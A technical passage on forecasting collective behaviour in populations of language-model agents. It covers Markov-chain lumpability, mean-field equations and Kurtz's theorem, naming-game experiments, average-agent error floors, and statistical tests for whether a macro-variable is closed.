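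The usefulness of a long-run forecast depends on how long the deployment lasts. At 10,000 steps a week, the 1,000 copying agents, 300 of which start out using A, have about a 74 per cent chance of still being divided after half a year. If the provider replaces the model at that point, the long-run probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 may never apply. A forecaster should report a long-run figure only if the population settles in much less time than the deployment and the model version are expected to last.

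### After a shock

A model fitted in steady state contains the steady state's within-block weights. A shock can change these weights without changing any agent's behaviour. Suppose 500 of 1,000 agents are restless and switch options with probability 0.5 per step, while the other 500 are steady and switch with probability 0.01. In the long run, half of each type uses A. A forecaster who looks only at totals then finds that 25.5 per cent of each option's users switch at every step, and a model with this rate correctly predicts a long-run share of 50 per cent for A.

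Now an outage moves every agent to B. The table compares the model's forecast for the share of A users with the expected share.

| Steps after the shock | Forecast | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 38.0% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 48.6% | 27.4% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 46.7% |

The first forecast is correct because half the users of B are still restless. But the restless agents return first, like the fast adopters in the earlier example, and leave the steady ones behind. The model forecasts an almost complete recovery within five steps, while the real population needs more than a hundred. Years of steady-state data on the average share would not have revealed the problem. Counting the A users of each type separately would solve it.

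Closure protects against this kind of failure because it makes the weights irrelevant, but it does not make up for missing data. In the switching model, the number of A users among 1,000 stays so close to 500 that a log from the steady state will practically never include 300. If an operator sets the number to 300, the forecaster has to extrapolate the transition probabilities or measure the agents' responses at 300 directly.

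An intervention can also change the fitted probabilities, in which case the guarantees that Rosas and colleagues give for interventions no longer hold. Suppose agents read a board that normally reflects how many of them use A. In the log, when many agents use A, the board is full of posts favouring A, and both persist. If an operator switches 300 agents to A but leaves the board alone, the log may contain no example of that combination, and the agents may soon switch back. Giving the agents a new prompt or model is a bigger change and requires a new chain.

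The conditions therefore differ from one deployer's question to the next:

| Question | What the forecast needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| What share will use A next week? | A closed macro-variable, or a small enough error over a week's steps; otherwise, weights that match the population as it is today | A good fit to the long-run share |
| How long until the population tips? | A closed macro-variable with no block that mixes tipped and untipped states, or fast mixing inside each block and rare exits; in either case, accurate probabilities near the tipping point | Correct odds on the winner, or a long calm period |
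| What share will use A in the long run? | A unique stationary distribution, stationary weights if the macro-variable is not closed, and a deployment that outlasts the settling time | A small one-step error in a slow population |
| Which convention will win? | A population that does end in consensus, and either a closed macro-variable with precisely measured probabilities or a conserved average whose starting value is known | An accurate forecast for the next step, or agents with no initial preference |

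## Large populations and mean-field equations

Counting every kind of agent separately can leave a forecaster with far too many macro-states. For example, 100 agents with full five-meeting memories have 10^145 possible count vectors. When the population is large, the forecaster can use *mean-field equations* instead. Each one treats the share of agents in one state as a smooth quantity and gives its rate of change, with no randomness. Agents with 1,024 memory states need 1,024 equations, however many agents there are.

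If the number of A users is strongly lumpable, the lumped chain gives the exact probability of every possible future number of A users, for any population size. The mean-field equation gives a single path, which is only approximate for a finite population. *Strong approximation of density dependent Markov chains on bounded domains* (2017) notes that this path leaves out the distribution's variance, skew and tails, and whether it has two peaks. A deployer therefore cannot get the probability of a rare outcome from the equation alone.

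### Deriving the equation for two options

Darling and Norris (2007), in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, calculate the *drift*, the expected change per unit of time, by multiplying each possible change by its rate and adding up the results.

Take N agents with two options, and let x be the share using A. One agent at a time can change, so the number of users rises by one with probability u(x) at each step and falls by one with probability d(x). Call N steps a round, in which each agent has one turn on average. Every change moves the share by 1/N, so the drift per round is N × (1/N) × [u(x) − d(x)]. The N cancels, which leaves

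dx/dt = u(x) − d(x),

with t measured in rounds. The table applies this to the two toy populations from the start and to agents that choose A with probability P(x) when they see a share of x.

| Population | Rise, u(x) | Fall, d(x) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching model | 1 − x | x | dx/dt = 1 − 2x |
| Copying model | x(1 − x) | x(1 − x) | dx/dt = 0 |
| Agents with response P(x) | (1 − x)P(x) | x[1 − P(x)] | dx/dt = P(x) − x |

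Starting from a share of 30 per cent, the switching model's equation gives 47 per cent after one round and very nearly 50 per cent after three. In the copying model's equation, the share stays at 30 per cent. Real copying agents drift away from 30 per cent by chance until they all choose the same option. The next table shows how population size affects this drift, with deviations given as standard deviations in percentage points.

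| Agents | Copying: deviation after 10 rounds | Switching: deviation after 10 rounds | Copying: mean rounds to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1.6 | 610 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 610,000 |

Multiplying the number of agents by 100 makes the random error ten times smaller for forecasts over the same number of rounds. But every one of these copying populations eventually reaches consensus, which the equation never predicts, so adding agents delays the equation's failure but doesn't prevent it.

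### Kurtz's theorem

The mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that the random share follows the equation in large populations. *Fundamental Results on Fluid Approximations of Stochastic Process Algebra Models* (2010) restates the theorem for chains in continuous time, where agents act at random moments instead of in numbered steps. It has four conditions:

- The rates are *density-dependent*. In a population of N agents, a change of l in the counts k happens at rate N × f(k/N, l), so the population size enters only through the shares and the overall factor N.
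- Within any bounded region of shares, the rates multiplied by the sizes of the changes have a finite sum.
- The drift F(x) is *Lipschitz* in any such region. This means that moving the share by some amount changes the drift by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.
- The starting shares approach a fixed value x₀ as N grows.

Then, for any fixed time t, the largest gap up to time t between the random shares and the solution of dx/dt = F(x) goes to zero with probability 1.

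Learned agents can break these conditions. If an agent's tendency to follow the majority weakens as its list of peers gets longer, as De Marzo and colleagues found for most of their models, the same share produces a different response in a larger group, so the rates are not density-dependent. An agent that switches from "always B" to "always A" when A's share reaches 50 per cent breaks the Lipschitz condition, and the equation then does not determine what happens after an even split.

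Kurtz also found the size of the error. Prodhomme (2020), in *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales*, restates the result: over a fixed period, the random share equals the equation's solution plus roughly normal fluctuations proportional to 1/√N. For one macro-variable, the variance of the share is v/N, where v follows its own equation,

dv/dt = 2F′(x)v + u(x) + d(x).

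The last two terms add new randomness at every step, and the first shrinks or magnifies the randomness that has already built up. In the switching model F′ = −2 and u + d = 1, so v settles at 1/4. With 1,000 agents that gives a standard deviation of 0.016, or 16 users, the same as the exact binomial result. A forecaster can therefore get a normal approximation to the spread with little extra computation.

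For a given N, the proven bounds on the error are much larger than the typical error. Darling and Norris bound the probability that the share differs from the equation's solution by more than a chosen amount. Applied to the switching model, their simplest bound requires about 16 million agents to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the share stays within five points of the solution for one round, and 1.7 billion for two rounds. Yet with only 1,000 agents, five points is already more than three standard deviations. The bound is so loose because it allows for early errors growing exponentially with time, whereas in this model they shrink.

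### How much closure the equation needs

The proof in Darling and Norris also makes the link to lumpability precise. It requires the true drift in each micro-state to be close to a function of the quantities the forecaster has chosen to track, at least when added up over the forecast period. This condition is weaker than strong lumpability because it restricts only the average change, not the probability of each move.

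In the example of two communities of 50 copying agents, the total number of users is not closed, but it is always as likely to fall as to rise, so its drift is zero in every micro-state. The equation dx/dt = 0 is therefore correct for the total, and in larger populations of this kind the total stays close to its starting value over any fixed number of rounds. A forecaster still has to know how the users are divided between the communities to predict the spread around that value.

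Adding agents doesn't fix the forecast if the drift depends on something the forecaster left out. In the earlier population of fast and slow adopters, the forecast from a single average rate is 14 points too high after five steps. With a million agents, the random variation almost vanishes, but this error remains unless the forecaster writes separate equations for the fast and slow halves.

### Why a good fit does not settle the long run

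Kurtz's theorem covers a fixed period as the population grows, whereas a long-run forecast keeps the population fixed as time grows. The order of these limits matters, as the copying model showed, so *Mean-field analysis of load balancing principles in large scale systems* (2023) states separate theorems for the two cases, with extra conditions for the long run. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of Mean-Field Models* (2015), extending the result to the long run requires proving that the equation is stable and that the two limits can be taken in either order with the same result.

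Benaïm and Le Boudec (2011), in *On Mean Field Convergence and Stationary Regime*, worked out what follows without those steps. Suppose that as N grows, the random process approaches the deterministic path at every fixed time, from every convergent sequence of starting points. Suppose also that the stationary distributions for each population size approach some limit. Then that limit is *invariant* under the equation, meaning that a starting share drawn from it and evolved by the equation keeps the same distribution at all later times.

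The proof is short. Running the random process for a time t doesn't change its stationary distribution. In a large population, running the process is almost the same as following the mean-field equation for the same time. So in the limit, following the equation doesn't change the distribution either.

If every path of the equation leads to the same point, the only invariant distribution puts all its probability on that point. The equation then gives the correct long-run share, provided that probability doesn't escape to infinity, which is impossible here because shares lie between 0 and 1. If there are several stable points, any mixture of them is invariant, and the theorem doesn't determine which mixture the population approaches.

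Majority-following agents have this problem. With De Marzo and colleagues' response function, the difference m between the share of A and the share of B follows

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

At β = 1.2, this equation has two stable points, with 83 per cent of the agents on A or 83 per cent on B. Under the equation, any population that starts with an A majority keeps it forever. In a finite population, the majority eventually switches sides by chance. A standard approximation for chains that move one step at a time gives an average wait of a few hundred rounds with 100 agents and about a trillion with 1,000. Both populations spend half their time on each side in the long run, but the switching is observable in practice only in the smaller one.

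A slight preference for A makes the mixture depend on the number of agents. Suppose the agents choose A with probability 0.505 instead of 0.5 when the group is evenly split, which means adding 0.01 inside the tanh. The two stable points hardly move, but by the same approximation, the long-run share of time with an A majority becomes about 79 per cent for 100 agents and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. A forecaster who solved only the mean-field equation would see two nearly equal outcomes in both cases.

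The equation may also have solutions that never settle. Le Boudec (2010), in *The Stationary Behaviour of Fluid Limits of Reversible Processes*, warns against the common shortcut of solving F(x) = 0 to forecast long-run behaviour. In one analysis of a wireless network, the shortcut failed for some settings because the solutions cycled. He proves that the shortcut is safe for *reversible* processes, which have the same long-run statistics whether run forwards or backwards. Their long-run distribution concentrates on the points where F(x) = 0.

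If the number of A users is closed, changes by at most one at a time and can always move in both directions, then it is reversible, so two-option populations of this kind can't cycle. Agents with memory have many more states, and their counts need not be reversible. If they respond to what they saw several meetings ago, the population could repeatedly overshoot and swing back.

For a large population near a stable point, the equation remains useful far beyond Kurtz's fixed period. The general error bound grows so fast with time that it covers only about log N rounds. Prodhomme proves that if small disturbances die out exponentially, the normal approximation holds for a time that grows almost exponentially with N. The result applies to populations that start in the stable point's *basin of attraction*, the set of shares from which the equation leads to that point. With thousands of agents,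 a deployer interested in long-run behaviour often needs to know which basin the population is in now.

### A naming game followed through its memory states

Flint and colleagues used a mean-field equation to explain why their language-model agents become more predictable in larger groups. They tested Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". All agents in a population used the same model and started with empty memories. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. For every model and word pair, the researchers recorded the model's response to each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used this table to simulate the game, usually 1,000 times per population size.

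With 24 agents, the winning word depended strongly on the model. Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference. The researchers compared these results with a simpler theory in which each agent has one fixed bias, whatever it remembers. Phi came closest to this theory but still departed strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs. Measuring how an agent chooses before its first meeting is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the full table.

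The winner became more certain as the group grew. When Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall", the same word won all 1,000 runs with only two agents, although the other word could still have a probability of winning of up to 0.3 per cent. When Qwen agents chose between "Black" and "White", either word could win until the population reached about 10,000. Group size could also change which word was favoured. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

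To explain the pattern, the researchers wrote one equation for the share x_k of agents in each memory state k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Each agent has one meeting per unit of time on average. The first term removes agents from state k, because every meeting gives them a new memory. The double sum adds the agents that arrive in state k. In this sum, x_i x_j is the probability that an agent in state i meets one in state j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent ends up in state k.

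The response table supplies these probabilities, so nothing in the equation has to be fitted to the group's behaviour. Let q(i) be the probability that an agent with memory i chooses the first word. When this agent meets a partner with memory j, both choose that word with probability q(i)q(j), only the agent does with probability q(i)[1 − q(j)], only the partner does with probability [1 − q(i)]q(j), and neither does with probability [1 − q(i)][1 − q(j)]. In each case, the agent adds both choices to its memory and drops the oldest meeting if the memory is full.

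The equation tracks memory states because the share of agents using a word is not closed in general. Suppose agents remember only their latest meeting. They repeat a word that matched, and after a mismatch they choose A with probability 0.7. In one population, half the agents last matched on A and half last matched on B. In another, every agent's last meeting was a mismatch, and half the agents said A. The share of agents who last used A is one half in both populations, but at the next meeting a randomly chosen agent says A with probability 0.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The counts of agents in each memory state are closed, and they differ between the two populations.

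Consensus on a word is a fixed point of the equation if an agent that remembers nothing else always chooses it. Strictly, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly 1, so consensus can only be a very long-lived state. To find out whether a small number of dissenters would spread or die out, Flint and colleagues calculated the largest *eigenvalue* at each consensus, the growth rate of the disturbance that is slowest to fade. If it is negative, the consensus is stable. Counting the signs in their results gives:

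| Model | Both consensuses stable | One stable, one unstable | Borderline or both unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 11 pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 8 pairs | 2 pairs | 1 pair |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 pairs | 6 pairs | 3 pairs |

Both words are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations, so in those cases the equation's outcome depends on where the population starts. The simulated populations always started with empty memories, a state in the basin of one of the words. Early chance meetings can push a small population into the other basin, but in a large one the shares stay close to the equation's path, and the population always settles on the same word.

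This certainty applies to a population that starts from scratch. If a deployer restarted a large GPT-4o population with memories full of the losing word, the equation implies that the losing word would survive. For the six Llama pairs with only one stable word, a small group of dissenters could overturn a consensus on the other word, though dissent by only a handful of agents might still die out by chance.

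The equation also accounts for some failures to agree. For Llama populations with the words "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable. With "old" and "young", consensus on one word is unstable and consensus on the other is borderline. In these cases, large populations kept using both words, while small ones usually reached consensus. This is expected if the shares settle at a mixture under the equation and only chance can move the population away from it.

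The researchers checked the response tables using a version in which agents remember three meetings. They prompted Phi 1,000 times for each of the 64 full memories. Four of the 64 response frequencies differed significantly from the stored probabilities at the 5 per cent level, compared with about three expected by chance. All of these results are for identical agents that meet at random.

### When more agents stop helping

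A computer can easily track 1,365 shares, but measuring every response can be expensive. Itkin asks when an even simpler model, which follows a single average agent, is enough, and concludes that this depends mainly on what each agent sees.

| What an agent sees | Error of the average-agent model as N grows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One signal common to everyone | falls as 1/√N | none needed |
| A signal shared within its community | levels off, at a height set by the number of communities | one average per community |
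| Only its neighbours | depends on the network, and can grow | track pairs of neighbours, and memory if it matters |

OASIS, a simulator of social media with up to a million agents, contains two of these cases. One of its feeds ranks posts by a single popularity score shared by all users, and another selects posts by interest. Itkin fitted a response function to 800 decisions by DeepSeek and ran it with both feeds. With the common ranking, a model of the average agent was accurate for large populations. With the interest feed, the model's error fell only as the number of communities grew, unless Itkin modelled each community separately.

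The result for a common signal has a simple proof. Let each agent's next state be a times its present state, plus a response f(g) to the population average g, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over all agents gives

next g = a·g + f(g) + average noise,

and the average noise has standard deviation σ/√N. The function f can have any shape, because every agent puts the same number into it. But the dependence on the agent's own state has to be linear. If agents far from the average respond disproportionately, the average no longer determines its own expected change.

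When agents read the signal differently, the shape of f affects the accuracy of the average-agent model. Suppose the response is g² and the true signal is 0.5, but half the agents read 0.4 and half read 0.6. Their average response is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, while the average-agent model gives 0.25. Adding more agents does not remove this difference of 0.01, so it sets a floor under the model's error. For small independent reading errors with variance s², the difference is approximately ½f″(g)s². Itkin calls it the Jensen bias, after Jensen's inequality.

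The error of the average-agent model therefore has a random part, which shrinks as 1/√N, and a bias, which does not. They are equal at

N* = v/b²,

where b is the bias and v is the variance of a single agent's response caused by its misreading. Beyond this size, extra agents bring little improvement. If all agents in a community share the same misreading, the number of communities takes the place of N in this formula, and adding agents within communities doesn't help.

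Itkin tested these ideas on DeepSeek's decisions in the simulated economy EconAgent. He fitted one curve for whether a household works and another for how much it spends, then simulated populations of 100 to 3,200 households that followed the curves. The spending curve is nearly straight, with N* of about 25,000, and its error kept falling as the population grew. The work curve levels off sharply, with N* of about 29, and its error stayed at 0.018 because 100 households were already more than enough to reach the floor.

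Itkin had registered five predictions for each curve. All five held for spending, but two failed for work. He had predicted that the error from independent misreadings would vanish in large populations, but it levelled off at 0.018. He had also predicted that the error from misreadings shared within communities would fall by a factor of 4.0 between 5 communities and 80, but the measured factor was 1.93. Itkin attributed both failures to the curve's bias, which he calculated at 0.018. That equals the level at which the first error stopped falling, and it implies a factor of about 2.0 for the communities. The agreement is impressive for a calculation with no free parameters, but he proposed the explanation after seeing the results. He also notes that he saved his predictions and results to his repository together, so its history can't prove which came first.

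He then repeated the test on thirteen sets of decisions from models by five companies. The theory's three core predictions were that a common signal averages out, that a community signal leaves an error that adding agents doesn't remove, and that modelling each community corrects this error. All three held for twelve of the sets. The exception was GPT-4o mini, for which the correction reduced the error by less than the factor of two that Itkin had required. Across models, the bias ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018, and the population size at which adding agents stopped reducing the error ranged from about 100,000 down to 140. The 140 comes from the same DeepSeek decisions as the 29 above, but Itkin read it off the simulated errors instead of calculating it, so these sizes are accurate only to within a factor of several.

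In these tests, the households followed fitted curves, and the experimenter supplied the misreadings. The results therefore show how errors combine in a population with a response function like DeepSeek's. They do not show how much live agents misread a feed or whether they misread it in the same way, so a deployer would have to measure both.

Neighbour-only signals are harder to summarise because no single error curve covers them. Itkin's example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents in which news of a party reached 13 of them. In his well-mixed model, where every informed agent could talk to everyone, the news reached all 25. On a network with about six acquaintances per agent, it reached 11.4 on average, but this figure ranged from about 7 to 19 as he varied the number of acquaintances from four to ten. He didn't have the town's actual network, so the match with 13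 is weak evidence for the network model. The evidence against the well-mixed model is stronger, since its result was nearly twice the actual number. In another simulation, of polarised opinions, the average agent's error grew with the population when the number of contacts per agent also grew, and stayed level when that number was fixed.

### Which of Itkin's results are proved

The result for a common signal is a theorem for agents of the linear form above. Another theorem establishes the floor, showing that the average error of independently misreading groups converges to the bias as the number of groups grows. The formulas for N* and for how the error approaches the floor are exact only if the response is a straight line, in which case the bias is zero. For curved responses, they are first approximations. Itkin also describes the total error as a sum of three terms, for who sees whom,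 memory and curvature, but he presents this sum as a way of organising the cases and has not derived it.

All of these results concern a single step. To extend them, Itkin proves the general form of the bound used in the earlier tipping-point example. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, the error after T steps is at most

ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

As with the bounds for lumped chains, the error levels off if L is below 1, but the bound grows exponentially if L is above 1. For example, L is 1.9 near an even split in a group whose members all update together and follow the majority with β = 1.9, the value he measured for DeepSeek. An error of 0.001 per round could then reach 0.026 after five rounds and 0.68 after ten. A floor of 0.018 is small for a population that returns to the same share after every disturbance, but it could decide the outcome in one that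 is close to tipping.

### Question answering in networks of language models

In mean-field models of question answering, the states describe whether an agent's answer is right. The 2025 model by Jain and colleagues has a separate equation for the agents that listen to each given number of others, and it rests on these assumptions:

- An agent's next answer depends only on its present answer and those of the agents it listens to, and agents that listen to the same number of others respond identically.
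- The answers an agent hears are like independent draws from all the links in the network, so agents with many listeners count for more.
- Agents update one at a time.

The second assumption has the same weakness as any method that counts agents by their number of contacts. If teams mostly talk among themselves, an agent in a mistaken team hears more mistakes than the network-wide average.

The researchers estimated the transition probabilities either by counting or with a *random utility model*, in which each possible answer has a score plus random noise and the agent gives the answer with the highest total. With their choice of noise, this model amounts to a logistic regression. They fitted the equation to the first 150 interactions of 100 agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about one and a half updates per agent, and compared its path with the actual shares. The average correlation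 over ten runs was 0.93 with counting and 0.90 with the utility model.

A high correlation shows that the forecast rises and falls at the right times, but not that its level is right. The reported average Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.04. If it was computed with natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality allows an average error of up to about 15 percentage points, although the real error may be much smaller. The fit is encouraging as a short-term forecast, but it leaves the final share of correct agents uncertain.

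For a version with only truthful and hallucinating agents, Jain and colleagues prove that the equation leads to the same outcome from every starting point if S/(4η) < 1. Here S is the greatest sensitivity of an agent's score difference to the share of truthful neighbours, and η is the smallest possible sum of the probabilities of switching in the two directions. For agents that follow De Marzo and colleagues' tanh response, S is 4β and η is 1, so the condition becomes β < 1, which is exactly the range in which a group returns to an even split instead of forming a lasting majority.

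Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents with three states: correct, uncertain and hallucinated. One randomly chosen agent updates at a time, and its transition probabilities depend only on the share of the population in each state. If every transition has probability at least ε, and these probabilities vary with the shares at a rate of at most L, where L < 3ε, then two results hold. As the population grows, the random shares follow the mean-field equation over any fixed period, and the equation leads to the same shares from every starting point.

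These conditions exclude strong herding. Together, they imply that an agent's probability of giving any particular answer changes by less than one half when a unanimously wrong population is replaced with a unanimously correct one. The theorem doesn't cover groups whose agents follow the majority more strongly than this, though such groups may still have only one outcome. These are the groups in which a deployer would most want to know whether a false answer can take over.

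Krishnamurthy and colleagues state that the theorem applies to the simplified population, whose shares are closed by assumption. How well this population describes actual language models depends on how accurate the fitted probabilities are and whether that assumption holds. The random utility model can approximate any continuous, strictly positive transition probabilities, so enough data can produce a good fit. But if the agents' documents, neighbours or earlier messages also affect their transitions, a better fit won't make the shares closed.

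Jain and colleagues' equation contains the distribution of links but not the number of agents, so in large networks of the same kind the final shares should stop changing with size. But in their experiments, going from 100 agents to 500 did not always raise the share of truthful agents relative to hallucinating ones, and on questions about facts that had changed since the models' training, larger networks ended up less truthful. This discrepancy may have arisen because the agents updated in parallel, unlike those in the equation, because 100 agents are too few for the approximation, or because the larger networks differed in some way that the degree classes do not record.

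## Testing closure on logs and controlled runs

A deployer who has records of a population but no transition matrix has to estimate how the macro-variable moves, then look for signs that anything besides its present value affects its next value. With enough data, the deployer can show that a macro-variable is not closed. If no such signs appear, the deployer can put an upper limit on how far the variable could be from closed, but cannot prove that it is exactly closed.

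### Choosing the bins and the time step

The forecaster first decides how to group values of the macro-variable into bins and how much time to leave between observations (the *lag*). Chemists have faced the same choices since the late 1990s in building *Markov state models*. They simulate a molecule atom by atom, sort its shapes into a limited number of states, and count how often it moves between states within one lag. Specialists still disagree about how best to do this (Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *LiveCoMS Roundtable*).

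*Constructing Markov State Models of Reduced Complexity from Agent-Based Simulation Data* (Hallier and Hartmann, 2016) applies the method to 11 agents who each use silver or gold as currency. At each step, one randomly drawn agent reconsiders. With probability 0.7 it takes the currency that most agents use, and otherwise it picks one at random. The number of silver users has closed dynamics. If the forecaster instead records only which currency has the majority, the fitted chain changes majority with probability 0.0011 per step, so a majority should last about 900 steps.

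This exaggerates how often the convention changes. Just after a sixth agent has switched to silver, the majority returns to gold at the next step with probability 6/11 × 0.15 = 0.082, about 75 times the average rate. Many changes of majority are therefore soon reversed. Hallier and Hartmann also build a chain from two *core sets*, in this case unanimity on silver and unanimity on gold. A population in between belongs partly to each core set, according to its chance of reaching that set first. This chain changes state with probability 0.0007 per step, or about once in 1,400 steps.

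A longer lag also removes most brief crossings, because they begin and end between two observations. To choose the lag τ, modellers calculate the *implied timescale*

t(τ) = −τ/ln λ(τ),

where λ(τ) is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix estimated at that lag. The timescale measures how long the population takes to forget its starting state, and for a Markov chain it is the same at every lag. For the majority in the currency game, it is about 460 steps at a lag of 1 and 660 at a lag of 50, and it levels off near 700. A lag of 50 to 100 steps would therefore be reasonable. Constant timescales are encouraging but, as *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) points out, they are not a strict test of the Markov property.

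The chain cannot forecast anything that happens within a lag, so a longer lag leaves more out. This matters for forecasting when a population will tip, because the population might tip and return between two observations. In the *Roundtable*, Dinner and Weare deal with this by ending each recorded run when it reaches the target.

### Estimating the chain

The forecaster then counts the transitions between bins and divides each row of counts by its total. *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) notes that this simple estimate is unstable when data are scarce. For example, if three of ten visits to a bin are followed by a rise, the estimated probability of a rise is 0.30, but the margin of error is almost as large.

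Bowman's laboratory adds 1/K to every count, where K is the number of bins, so that no transition has an estimated probability of zero. With 101 bins and a row estimated from ten visits, the added counts supply 9 per cent of the row's probability. If the number of users changes by at most one per step, almost all of that 9 per cent goes to impossible jumps. A deployer should therefore add counts only to transitions that the population can make.

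*Markov State Models of protein-protein encounters* (2021) mentions a Bayesian method that draws many transition matrices compatible with the counts. The forecaster can calculate the forecast with each matrix and use the spread of the results to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. This estimate is reliable only if the macro-variable is a Markov chain. Until the tests support that, resampling whole runs is safer.

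The test data should also consist of whole runs that were not used for fitting. All the steps in a run share the same personas and files, so if a run is split between fitting and testing, a flexible model can score well by using details specific to that run.

### Three tests on logs

Write Y_t for the macro-variable at time t and X_t for the micro-state. The first test measures whether the previous value improves the forecast once the present value is known:

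I(Y_{t+1}; Y_{t−1} | Y_t) = Σ p(a, b, c) log₂[p(c | a, b)/p(c | b)].

Here a, b and c are the previous, present and next values, and the sum runs over all their combinations. This *conditional mutual information* is the average number of bits that the previous value adds about the next value when the present value is already known. It is zero if the macro-variable is a Markov chain.

For example, the traveller in Oz records only whether it snows each day. On a day without snow, the chance of snow tomorrow is 0.333 on average, but it is 0.375 if snow fell yesterday and 0.313 if it did not. Averaged over all days, also knowing whether it snowed yesterday reduces the uncertainty about tomorrow by only 0.0017 bits. The traveller would need about 4,100 days of records to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this dependence at the 5 per cent level.

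Estimates of this quantity are too high on average, because in a finite record earlier history always seems to improve prediction a little, even when it doesn't. *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis, 2013) gives an approximate formula for the excess. For one extra step of history, K bins and N observations, it is K(K − 1)²/(2N) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. With 20 bins and 10,000 observations, the excess is about half a bit, hundreds of times the real effect in Oz.

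They therefore compare the estimate with estimates from shuffled copies of the record. In simulations with two symbols and 500 observations, their method identified a memory of two steps in 81 of 100 records and a memory of seven steps in 73. A standard alternative, the Bayesian information criterion, never identified the seven-step memory. For records so long that shuffling takes too much time, *Markov chain order estimation with parametric significance tests of conditional mutual information* (Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis, 2015) proposes calculating the significance limits from a formula instead.

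Shuffling is a poor comparison for a head count that changes by one at a time. Such a record contains few distinct triples of values, while its shuffled copies contain many. This inflates the estimates from the copies more, which can hide real memory. Records of the same length simulated from the fitted macro chain give a better comparison. The forecaster should also test values further back, since a test that covers only two past steps can miss an agent's tendency to repeat what it did three steps ago.

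The second test measures whether micro-level data improve the forecast:

I(Y_{t+1}; X_t | Y_t).

For the traveller, this means recording whether each snowless day was sunny or rainy. That record adds 0.026 bits to the forecast, 16 times as much as the previous day's entry, and about 210 days of records would be enough to detect it. Atay and colleagues prove that the micro-state always adds at least as much information as the macro-variable's entire past. If the micro-state adds nothing to the forecast, the past adds nothing either, but the past can add nothing even when the micro-state adds something. This happens with the planning agent, which decides its next option one step ahead. Its past options add nothing, while its plan adds a full bit.

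A population's micro-state is far too large to put into the formula, so the forecaster has to choose a few features, such as how many A users run each model version or have many contacts. One practical method is to train two models to forecast the next macro-value, one from the present value alone and the other from the present value and the features. The forecaster then compares them on the runs set aside. If the second model assigns higher probabilities to what happened, the macro-variable is probably not closed. A poor fit in the first model could produce the same result, so that model should be flexible enough to learn a separate set of probabilities for every bin. If the features don't improve the forecast, the macro-variable might still not be closed, because other features could improve it.

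The third test is the *Chapman–Kolmogorov test*, which compares forecasts over several steps. If T(τ) is the matrix estimated at lag τ, then a Markov chain satisfies

T(kτ) = T(τ)^k

for every whole number k, apart from sampling error. The traveller's one-step matrix, squared, gives a 0.389 chance of snow two days after a snowless day, while the true figure is 0.375. The test is useful because the forecaster can set k to the deployer's horizon and see how large the error is there.

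However, it compares only two points in time, so it can miss a pattern that involves three. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B by coin flip at the first two steps of every three, and at the third uses A if the first two options matched and B otherwise. Any two of its options are independent, so every entry in every estimated matrix is 1/2 and the test misses the pattern. The first test detects it, because two matching options in a row raise the probability of A at the next step from 1/2 to 2/3.

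### How memory arises in the contrarian voter model

In most populations, we can only estimate these quantities. Banisch (2014) calculated the memory exactly for one model in *From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model*. At each step in the model, a randomly drawn agent copies its partner's option with probability 1 − p and takes the opposite option with probability p. An agent can therefore always leave a consensus, so the population never stops changing.

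If all agents are equally likely to meet, the total number of A users is closed. With 100 agents and p = 1/101, every total from 0 to 100 is equally common in the long run. With a smaller p, the population spends most of its time near one consensus or the other, and with a larger p it stays near an even split.

Banisch then divided the 100 agents into two communities of 50. The coupling r is the probability of drawing a given pair from different communities, divided by the probability for a pair from the same community. To measure the memory of the total, he used the *block entropy* H_m, the uncertainty about a sequence of m successive totals. His simplest measure is

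I₁ = (H₂ − H₁) − (H₃ − H₂).

The first bracket is the uncertainty about the next total given the present one, and the second is the uncertainty given the previous one as well. I₁ is therefore the same quantity as in the first test. A second measure, I₂, replaces the second bracket with H₄ − H₃ and so includes two earlier totals. Banisch calculated both measures from the closed chain that counts users in each community separately.

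Both measures are zero at r = 1, where the communities mix completely. Memory is strongest when r is low and the links between communities are weak, but it does not always rise as r falls, particularly at p = 0.001. The second earlier total adds almost as much information as the first, so the memory extends over more than one step.

Memory also depends on the contrarian rate p. It is greatest at intermediate values and small on either side. When p is very small, the total rarely changes, so there is little for its past to explain. At p = 1/2 the memory is zero for every coupling, because each agent's choice is a coin flip whoever its partner is. Atay and colleagues calculated the information in the micro-state for the same model and found that it exceeds both measures of memory, as their theorem requires.

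A total can therefore have little memory on average and still be a bad basis for some forecasts. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.01, a total of 50 rises at the next step with probability 0.255 if each community has 25 users, but only 0.010 if all 50 are in one community. An operator who can set up both populations can observe this difference without waiting for it to appear in a log.

### Preparing populations with the same total

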